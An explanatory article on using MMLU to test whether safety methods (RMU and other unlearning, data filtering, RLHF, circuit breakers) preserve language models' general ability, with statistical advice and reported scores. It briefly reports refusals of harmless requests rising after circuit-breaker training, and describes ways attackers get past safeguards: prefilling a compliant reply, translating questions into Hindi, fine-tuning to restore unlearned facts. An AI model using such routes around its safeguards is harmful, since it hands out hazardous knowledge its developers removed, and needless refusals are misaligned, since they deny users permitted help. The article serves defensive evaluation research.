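# MMLU as a test of whether safety interventions preserve a language model's general ability

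## What the check measures and what an unchanged score means

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Researchers use it to measure the general knowledge of language models. Those who alter a model to make it safer usually run MMLU before and after the change, and they offer a nearly unchanged score as evidence that the model kept its general ability.

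Researchers need evidence from MMLU because a safety method can appear to succeed by damaging the model's general ability. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. The model's biology score on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, fell from 63.70% to 24.65%. Its MMLU score also fell, from 58.10% to 25.25%. Both final scores are about what blind guessing gives on questions with four options. The biology score alone would have suggested complete success, when the model had also lost everything else MMLU covers.

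Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and representation engineering is a family of methods that read or change those numbers directly to control the model's behaviour. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining from scratch. The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses when developers train it to be safer or better behaved.

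### The exam and its scoring

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The paper counts 14,079 of these as test questions, but the test set in common use has 14,042. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. In one high-school mathematics question, the model must choose how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 from the options (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B.

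The usual procedure scores the model without having it write an answer. The researcher gives it a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, the new question with its four options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The scoring program compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D and takes the highest as the model's answer. Random guessing scores about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and they estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

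Scoring a model by its most probable answer letter takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it leaves out a great deal. A model that would respond to the question with a refusal or gibberish still has a most probable letter, so it can still get the question right. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) reports a related problem after using an unlearning method called JensUn to remove invented author biographies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MMLU fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%, but the model became badly repetitive on ordinary instructions, and a measure of varied wording fell from 546 to 236. With a second language model as judge, its answers had a win rate of 11% against the original model's, where 50% would mean parity.

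Scores also depend on the marking software. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same model outputs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. MMLU's letter comparison avoids this problem, but prompts and software still vary between laboratories, so a "before" score copied from another paper is a poor baseline.

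### How much of a change is noise

Suppose a model scores 58%. Those questions are a sample from a much larger pool that the examiners could have used, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard error, which is the typical size of that discrepancy:

√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At 58% on 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.8 points, either side of the score. On a subject with 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval extends almost ten points either side. A loss confined to one subject is therefore hard to establish from that subject's score, and it barely changes the total score. A model that fell from 58% to the 25% expected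 from guessing on one 100-question subject would lose 33 correct answers, or 0.2 points on the whole exam.

Both runs of a before-and-after check use the same questions. Questions that were hard for the model before the intervention mostly stay hard afterwards, so much of the error that comes from which questions were selected affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, in which the researcher calculates the difference on each question and computes the standard error from those differences. Combining the two scores' errors as if they came from separate exams gives √(0.42² + 0.42²), or about 0.59 points, which doesn't account for this cancellation.

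Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare a model's answers to each question before and after a change, using a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. Only questions that switch between right and wrong carry information about a loss. If b of N answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (b − c)/N. If the intervention caused no net loss, the standard error of that fall is √(f/N), where f is the share of questions that switched, (b + c)/N. For a model near 50% accuracy with f at 10%, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error about 2.2 times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also reports that paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired analysis can.

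In an invented example, a model answers 8,144 of 14,042 questions correctly, or 58.0%. After a safety intervention, 840 of its right answers become wrong and 700 of its wrong answers become right. A paper would report a one-point fall, to 57.0%, although 1,540 answers, 11% of the exam, changed between right and wrong. If the researchers treat the two runs as independent samples, the fall is 1.7 standard errors, below the customary threshold of 1.96, so they could truthfully report "no significant difference". If they compare the runs question by question, the standard error drops to 0.28 points and the fall becomes 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

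In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) called these changed answers "flips". They studied compressed models, which engineers shrink to save memory and computation. In most cases accuracy moved by two points or less while 5% or more of the answers changed, and the pattern held on MMLU. Singh later found an extreme case in a rough 2023 compression of a small model. On one MMLU subject with 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right, so the score did not change. But across 1,707 comparisons, the median share of changed answers was still about five times the median change in accuracy.

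Researchers disagree about whether flips amount to damage. Dutta and colleagues treat them as a measure of how far the compressed model has departed from the original. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur in unaltered models. In their tests, rerunning the same model or moving it to different hardware or software flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results because of tiny rounding errors. They also compared two compressed versions of one model with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, and only the second had measurably lost accuracy. Flips tend to fall on questions where the model's top two options are nearly tied, so many of them replace one guess with another. Kübler and colleagues seem right that a high flip rate does not establish harm, though it does show that an equal score can come from a different set of correct answers.

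### "No significant difference" and "preserved"

If a significance test finds no evidence that the score changed, the model may be unharmed, or the exam may have been too short to reveal the harm. To claim that ability was preserved, researchers need evidence that any loss is smaller than an amount they consider harmless. Statisticians call that amount an equivalence margin, and researchers should declare it before they see the result. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies wholly inside the margin.

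In the invented example, that interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.5 points. The intervention passes with a margin of two points and fails with a margin of one. The loss is statistically clear, but the intervention still passes at two points because the loss is smaller than that margin.

Singh works out how many questions such a claim requires. For the usual 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero, the number is

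n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √f / m)²

where m is the margin as a fraction. At the flip rate typical of compressed models on MMLU, 14%, a two-point margin needs 2,164 questions and a one-point margin needs 8,656. The full exam is long enough for both. At the higher flip rates in Singh's data, around 26%, a one-point margin would take roughly 16,000 questions, more than MMLU has. And the same arithmetic gives a 100-question subject a margin of about nine points at best. Flip rates after unlearning or refusal training could well differ from those after compression, so these numbers are a guide to planning and little more.

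Of the 16 published claims in Singh's sample that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none came with a numerical margin declared in advance or the question-by-question results that a reader would need to check the claim. The main results tables of Yang and colleagues and of Yüce and colleagues also give only total MMLU scores, which aren't enough to compute a paired error. A better example from related work is *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which adopts paired equivalence tests from an earlier method that fixes its bounds beforehand. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

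### Where papers from 2026 set the bar

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, divide each change in score by its standard error. They compare a model unlearned by an existing method with one unlearned by the same method plus their own addition, so the comparison doesn't test either model against the original. The MMLU score rises from 58.98% to 59.31%, a change of 0.59 standard errors. Every difference they can test this way, across a range of benchmarks, is within 1.2 standard errors, and they interpret the results as showing that capability is preserved.

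Another row of their table shows the weakness of that reading. The score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, drops by 3.7 points, and this too counts as preserved because the drop is only 0.67 standard errors. The benchmark is too short to distinguish a loss of that size from noise. The standard errors also appear, from their size, to be unpaired. Even so, the MMLU result would fit inside a two-point margin, with a 90% interval from about −0.6 to +1.3 points. The HumanEval interval would run from roughly −13 to +5.

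Yüce and colleagues accept any score at or above the original model's, since a rise may be a harmless side effect or noise, and they flag a fall of more than two points as material degradation. This tolerance is explicit, and two points is a sensible size for an exam with a standard error of 0.4. But they apply it to the observed score without a confidence interval. Treating every rise as safe also overlooks the possibility that gains in some subjects have offset losses in others.

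Yang and colleagues are far more lenient. They accept a 15% drop, and the passes and failures in their table show that they mean 15% of the starting score. A model that starts at 58.1% may therefore fall to 49.4%, a loss of 8.7 points. Guessing earns 25%, so that loss is about a quarter of the model's original margin above chance. Their own method passes on the biology task with 51.37%, a fall of 6.7 points, which is more than ten standard errors even on the unpaired calculation. The allowance is defensible for ranking methods that work without any examples of what the model should keep, which is the setting they study, but meeting it does not show that general ability is intact.

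### Why the exam is still in use

Singh notes in passing that the strongest models have saturated MMLU, meaning they score so close to the ceiling that the test barely distinguishes them. The answer key also contains mistakes, so the practical ceiling is below 100%. These mistakes matter less when comparing a model before and after an intervention than when ranking different models, because both runs include the same faulty questions. They still add noise, and an intervention that happens to push the model towards a wrong answer that the key marks as correct will raise its score.

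Research on unlearning mostly uses small open models, whose MMLU scores have plenty of room to fall. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, measured 74.7% for Qwen3-14B and 60.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any intervention. They then applied several methods to three successive removal requests, for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-14B's score to 23.9%, a drop too large to need a statistical test. Their own system, which leaves the model's weights alone and uses written rules to decide which questions to refuse, kept the score at about 73% while wrongly refusing around 3% of the MMLU questions. O³, a method designed for repeated removal requests, lowered the score to 61.9%. This loss of 12.8 points, or 17% of the starting score, would narrowly fail even the lenient rule of Yang and colleagues.

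## Unlearning hazardous knowledge while keeping the MMLU score

Most unlearning papers that use MMLU follow a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted a model that could no longer explain how to synthesise anthrax but could still explain how to culture yeast. Under their test, accuracy on WMDP should fall while scores on MMLU and MT-Bench hold steady. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn conversations in which a second language model, here GPT-4, grades the replies out of 10.

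WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge. They also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those private questions as on the public biology set, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive ones.

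Later researchers could easily use WMDP and MMLU together, because Li and colleagues released their questions and code, and one program can score both benchmarks the same way. MT-Bench takes more work because the model has to write replies and a second model has to grade them. Some later papers leave it out.

WMDP has its own weakness as a multiple-choice exam. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

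### How RMU works

Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. RMU fine-tunes the model so that the activations for hazardous text become useless to the later layers.

The researchers first choose a layer, ℓ, and draw a random direction u, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout. They also keep a frozen copy of the original model. On hazardous text, they compute the forget loss:

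L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

Here h_new is the activation vector at layer ℓ in the model under training, and c is a number that sets how long the target vector is. Lowering this loss drags every hazardous token towards the same large, meaningless vector. On harmless text, they compute the retain loss, where h_old is the frozen model's activation for the same token:

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

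This term penalises any drift from the original model. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They used layer 7 and updated weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7, which saves memory. To remove knowledge of two fields at once, they alternated between updates on biology text and cybersecurity text.

The biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity set consists of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The model never trains on the questions. For the retain set, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain text differed clearly from the hazardous text, since similar text could reteach the model what it was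 supposed to lose. As a result, the training provides no signal for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards what a novice's knowledge would look like. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that the gain came from making the activations larger, so Li and colleagues replaced the novice direction with a random one. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain the effect in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. After RMU, the model is less confident in each token it generates in reply to a hazardous question, and it produces wrong or nonsensical text.

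### The reported scores

Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. On the smallest, Zephyr-7B, they also tried three existing unlearning methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. SCRUB alternates between training the model to diverge from its original outputs on the forget set and training it to match them on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter most for the forget set and shrinks them.

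| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
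| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU brought WMDP accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. The older methods removed less hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU scores far more. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them.

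SCRUB's results show why the test should include MT-Bench. After unlearning with SCRUB, the model scored 51.2% on MMLU, which would fall within the 15% allowance that Yang, Zhong and colleagues used in *CALIBURN*. But its MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.43, so it was close to useless as an assistant. WMDP and MMLU alone would have shown only a moderate loss.

### Losses inside the average

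Li and colleagues also published scores for four MMLU subjects close to the hazardous material. Each cell gives the score before and after RMU.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

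Zephyr's virology score fell to the level of guessing and its computer security score fell by 20 points, but these losses barely change the MMLU total. The model went from 87 right answers to 43 on the 166 virology questions, and from 65 to 45 on the 100 computer security questions. That is 64 fewer right answers out of 14,042 questions, or 0.46 points. If RMU had done no other harm, Zephyr's MMLU score would have fallen from 58.1% to about 57.6%, which most readers would have called no change.

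The actual fall of one point is about 140 correct answers, so two subjects with under 2% of the questions account for nearly half of it. In Yi-34B, the same two subjects lost 96 correct answers, but the total fell by two points, or about 280. College biology and college computer science account for only 13 more. The remaining 170 or so were in the other 53 subjects, which the paper doesn't report separately.

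The size of the drop also depends on how the subject scores are averaged. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) gives all 57 subjects equal weight, however many questions each has. By that method, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would lower its MMLU score by 0.8 points instead of 0.46, which is still a small drop for the near-total loss of one subject.

Li and colleagues wrote that their method, RMU, "unlearns too much". They pointed to Wikitext as a cause and encouraged others to use the harmless biology and computing texts they had collected but not used.

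Some of this loss may be acceptable. Li and colleagues, who designed WMDP, deliberately included expert virology in the knowledge to remove because it leads towards weapons, and a model can hardly lose it without losing some of the ordinary virology it builds on. O'Brien and colleagues likewise left virology out of their measure of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP. The argument is weaker for computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers give vetted professionals access to the original model. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. These positions are reasonable, but each depends on a judgement about a particular subject, which a reader can't make from the total MMLU score.

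In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of ordinary, non-hazardous MMLU subjects from Zephyr, with openly licensed textbooks as the forget sets. They then tested the model on related subjects that RMU should have left intact.

| Field to forget | Score in that field | Neighbouring subjects | Full MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
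| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

The forget set for law covered international and professional law. The model was meant to retain jurisprudence, but measured against guessing, jurisprudence lost almost as much as the target did. It has only 108 questions, so losing 37 right answers lowered the total by only about 0.26 points. Most of the 4.1-point fall in full MMLU must have come from elsewhere, including the law questions that the model was meant to fail. The economics experiment lowered the total by almost as much, 3.6 points, but econometrics lost only 4.4 points. Judged by the totals alone, the two results would have seemed about equally precise.

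### One method, several MMLU costs

How much RMU lowers MMLU accuracy depends on the steering coefficient c. Dang and colleagues found that a larger c lowers accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU. They also found that RMU fails when the original activations are already longer than c, as they are in Zephyr's middle and later layers. The forget loss then does not converge, and the model keeps the hazardous knowledge.

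Adaptive RMU, a variant by Dang and colleagues, replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original activation's length for each piece of text. The target is then always longer than the original activation, and the method works at most layers. At layer 7 of Zephyr, with a multiple of five, biology accuracy fell to 23.7% and MMLU to 55.0%, compared with 28.8% and 56.8% in their own run of standard RMU. Dang and colleagues present this as a new best result. Adaptive RMU removes the last few points above guessing on WMDP, but it increases the MMLU loss from 1.3 points to 3.1. That loss exceeds the two-point tolerance of Yüce and colleagues, which standard RMU would meet.

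*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard RMU reduced Zephyr's WMDP biology accuracy to 25.6% and its MMLU score from 58.5% to 49.4%. That 9.1-point MMLU loss is much larger than the one-point loss Li and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Yang, Yu and colleagues reduced biology accuracy to the level of guessing, while Li and colleagues stopped at 31.2%. Differences in software and tuning could also contribute. A comparison between two unlearning methods therefore requires both to reach about the same WMDP score, because otherwise the one applied more gently will appear to be better.

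Yang, Yu and colleagues use MMLU as their only measure of retained ability in their WMDP experiments. Their method trains the model to be visibly uncertain about unlearned material, then replaces uncertain answers with a refusal. The resulting model scored 25.7% on WMDP biology and 52.6% on MMLU, the highest MMLU score among the methods they compared but 5.9 points below the original model. The strongest competitor scored 51.5% on MMLU, and both MMLU scores have a reported spread of about 2.5 points, so it is unclear whether their method preserves more ability. Its 5.9-point loss is larger than the one or two points that Li and colleagues described in 2024 as mostly retaining general ability.

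### Damage that MMLU caught and damage it missed

Doshi and Stickland tested LLMU and RMU on Zephyr-7B and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They removed either the WMDP material or all of biology, for which they collected Wikipedia articles. When they unlearned all of biology, they left the biology subjects out of the MMLU average so that the intended loss would not count as damage.

The MMLU score showed a serious failure when LLMU was used to remove the WMDP material from Llama. It fell from 65.1% to 51.2%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 5.17. RMU did better on both tests. Doshi and Stickland found a noticeable fall on both tests in almost every combination of model, method and dataset. The exception was RMU on Zephyr with WMDP, for which they used the model that Li and colleagues had released.

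Doshi and Stickland also used MMLU scores to choose which models to report. Models saved at different points in the same unlearning run can differ widely, so they searched through saved versions until they found one that scored less than 20% on the unlearning test, more than 50% on MMLU and more than 5 on MT-Bench. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but the final MMLU score describes the best version they found, not what the method usually produces.

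They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Version | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.90 | 13.6 |
| RMU, WMDP removed | 8.49 | 16.5 |
| RMU, biology removed | 10.3 | 38.6 |
| LLMU, WMDP removed | 30,300 | 25.7 |
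| LLMU, biology removed | 2.13 billion | 2,870 |

Zephyr's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a program that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. After LLMU removed the WMDP material, Zephyr predicted web text about that badly. After LLMU removed biology, it did vastly worse, which is possible only if the model is confidently wrong. Yet both versions had passed a search that required more than 50% on MMLU and a passable conversation score. The conversation score suggests that perplexity, which rises sharply with confident errors, may exaggerate the practical harm. But a model that predicts text this badly has not kept its general ability in any ordinary sense.

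Unlearning also left more of the hazardous knowledge intact than the test scores suggested. After unlearning with LLMU, Llama scored 3.0% on WMDP biology, but 37.4% when Doshi and Stickland translated the questions into Hindi. Further training on unrelated web text returned its score to the level before unlearning.

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used invented author biographies to study how an attacker can restore forgotten facts by fine-tuning the model on twenty of them. They traced the weakness to the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its most likely alternative. Almost all of the 14 unlearning methods they tested stopped lowering the margin while it was still above that of a model never trained on the biographies. They proposed Margin Calibration, a short extra round of training that lowers the margin further. In models with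 one billion parameters, it reduced the average overlap between the attacked model's answers and the true ones from 0.41 to 0.18.

MMLU scores showed that the extra training sometimes destroyed general ability. The one-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% before unlearning, and the existing methods alone left it at 46% to 48%. After Margin Calibration, the RMU version fell from 46.8% to 26.8%, and the SAMNPO and CRNPO versions fell to 25.6% and 28.7%. With eight billion parameters, the RMU version lost only 1.5 points. The pattern was reversed for JensUn, whose repetitive output Yüce and colleagues documented. It lost 3.4 points at the smallest size but fell from 66.9% to 23.5% at the largest, so testing only one model size would have missed one of these failures.

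The same paper reports damage that did not show up in MMLU scores. Before Margin Calibration, 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size stayed within two points of the original MMLU score. One of these, PDU on the smallest model, scored 46.3%, a drop of 1.7 points, but it scored zero on the biography benchmark's measure of what the model should have kept. That measure is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so one score near zero can drag down the whole. The zero therefore means that the model failed badly on at least one thing it was supposed to retain, not necessarily that it had lost everything.

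### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. The strict version discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the final stage of training and restored those it judged harmless.

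This design compares two models trained separately, one with the documents that the filter removes and one without them, so chance differences between training runs can affect the result along with the filter. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of unrelated ability on MMLU or on three benchmarks of common sense and reading. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, although they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

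Filtering may have different effects in models of other sizes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as models grew. This finding does not show whether performance on harmless neighbouring subjects also falls more in larger models.

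O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU more carefully than most. They reported one score for the 53 subjects far from the filtered material and another for high-school and college biology, which they wanted the model to keep. Separate scores prevent thousands of questions on law and history from hiding a loss in biology. The biology score is based on only 454 questions, though, so a loss of a few points could still go undetected. Both scores also exclude virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Neither score would therefore show whether filtering had damaged the model's performance in virology, the subject where RMU had harmed Zephyr most.

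## The cost of refusal training, adversarial training and representation methods

Unlike unlearning, which targets a model's knowledge, most safety training targets its behavior, such as whether it helps with a harmful request. This training can therefore weaken abilities that a knowledge test like MMLU measures poorly. The earliest research on the alignment tax did not use MMLU.

### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

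Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a very light intervention reduced models' performance. They put a 4,600-word prompt before the model's input, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and compared scores with and without it in models of up to 52 billion parameters. On two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but the formatting of the questions affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might reduce performance more.

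The next year, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a heavier intervention, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to GPT-3. In RLHF, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the language model is trained further to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, calls the result InstructGPT. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter model without worked examples in the prompt.

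| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The score on HellaSwag, the only multiple-choice test of the four, fell by 3.8 points. Scores on the other three, which require the model to write an answer, fell by 14 to 21 points. Some of that loss seems to reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. When Ouyang and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the version with pretraining text mixed in scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3. An exam scored by answer letter, such as MMLU, would probably have shown a much smaller drop than these reading and translation tasks.

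The remedy in the last column alternated RLHF updates with updates that make ordinary pretraining text more likely. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model would have been simpler, but it failed in the smallest model even at 100 times the default strength. InstructGPT also did not test refusal training, because Ouyang and colleagues let the model comply with potentially harmful requests.

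In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. They asked one group of workers to seek help from the model and another to provoke harmful replies, and trained on both sets of preferences. They tested the models on MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. Average accuracy across these benchmarks fell in small models. In the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, accuracy rose when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed the same when the prompt included them.

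Worked examples already show a model what kind of answer is expected, and RLHF added nothing when they were present, so the gain without them probably came from a better grasp of the format and not from new knowledge. Bai and colleagues note that 52-billion-parameter models produced the conversations that the workers judged, so the training data may have suited large models better than small ones. They also warn against extrapolating from small models to large ones. Most of the defences described below were tested on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Models of that size are now far more capable than they were in 2022, so parameter count alone is not enough to tell whether they should be compared with the small or the large models in that study.

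### Confidence after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 scored equally well on average before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams designed for humans. On a subset of MMLU, however, post-training made the model's calibration significantly worse.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right. MMLU accuracy depends only on which letter has the highest probability, so calibration can change while accuracy stays fixed. Suppose a model gives its preferred letter a 60% probability on each of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If training raises that probability to 90% without changing any of the letters, the model's MMLU score is still 60%, but its confidence is now 30 percentage points too high.

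This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, for instance to decide which answers a person should check. The loss would be easy to report, since every letter-scored MMLU run already produces the necessary numbers. OpenAI also ran its headline MMLU test, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%, on the model before post-training, so that figure doesn't measure any loss from RLHF.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding to written answers. It measures calibration over the meaning of an answer, so two wordings of the same answer count together. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated in this sense, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but post-training and step-by-step reasoning could each break the calibration. To examine post-training, the paper compares three successive versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned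 on example answers, and that version after further training on preferences.

### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who gets past the refusal, for instance by writing the first words of a compliant reply on the model's behalf, may find the harmful ability intact. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful text, whatever prompt produced them. Their method grew out of RMU, which pushes activations towards a fixed random direction, but it instead turns them away from their direction in the original model.

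On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and altered models. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers it to 0, and the maximum stops it from going further. On harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖

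The total is c_s·L_reroute + c_r·L_retain, with weights that change at each step t of a run of T steps:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T)  and  c_r = α·t/2T

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The rerouting and retain weights therefore start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and finish at 5 each. Training focuses first on disrupting the harmful activations, then increasingly on preserving the harmless ones. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

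The harmful set contained synthetic requests and replies. For Llama-3, which already refused many requests, Zou and colleagues removed some requests and kept the harmful replies, so that training would target the state a model is in after a successful attack. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, extra refusal examples. Leaving those refusals out made the model more robust but less capable.

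| Measure | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success (%) | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Six-benchmark average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests the model complied with, averaged over nine attacks and a condition with no attack. The reduction in attack success is very large relative to the loss of capability. When Zou and colleagues wrote the start of a compliant reply for the model to continue, the original Llama-3 complied 84.9% of the time and the altered model 3.3%. The tests used single requests, so they do not establish how well the defence works over a long conversation.

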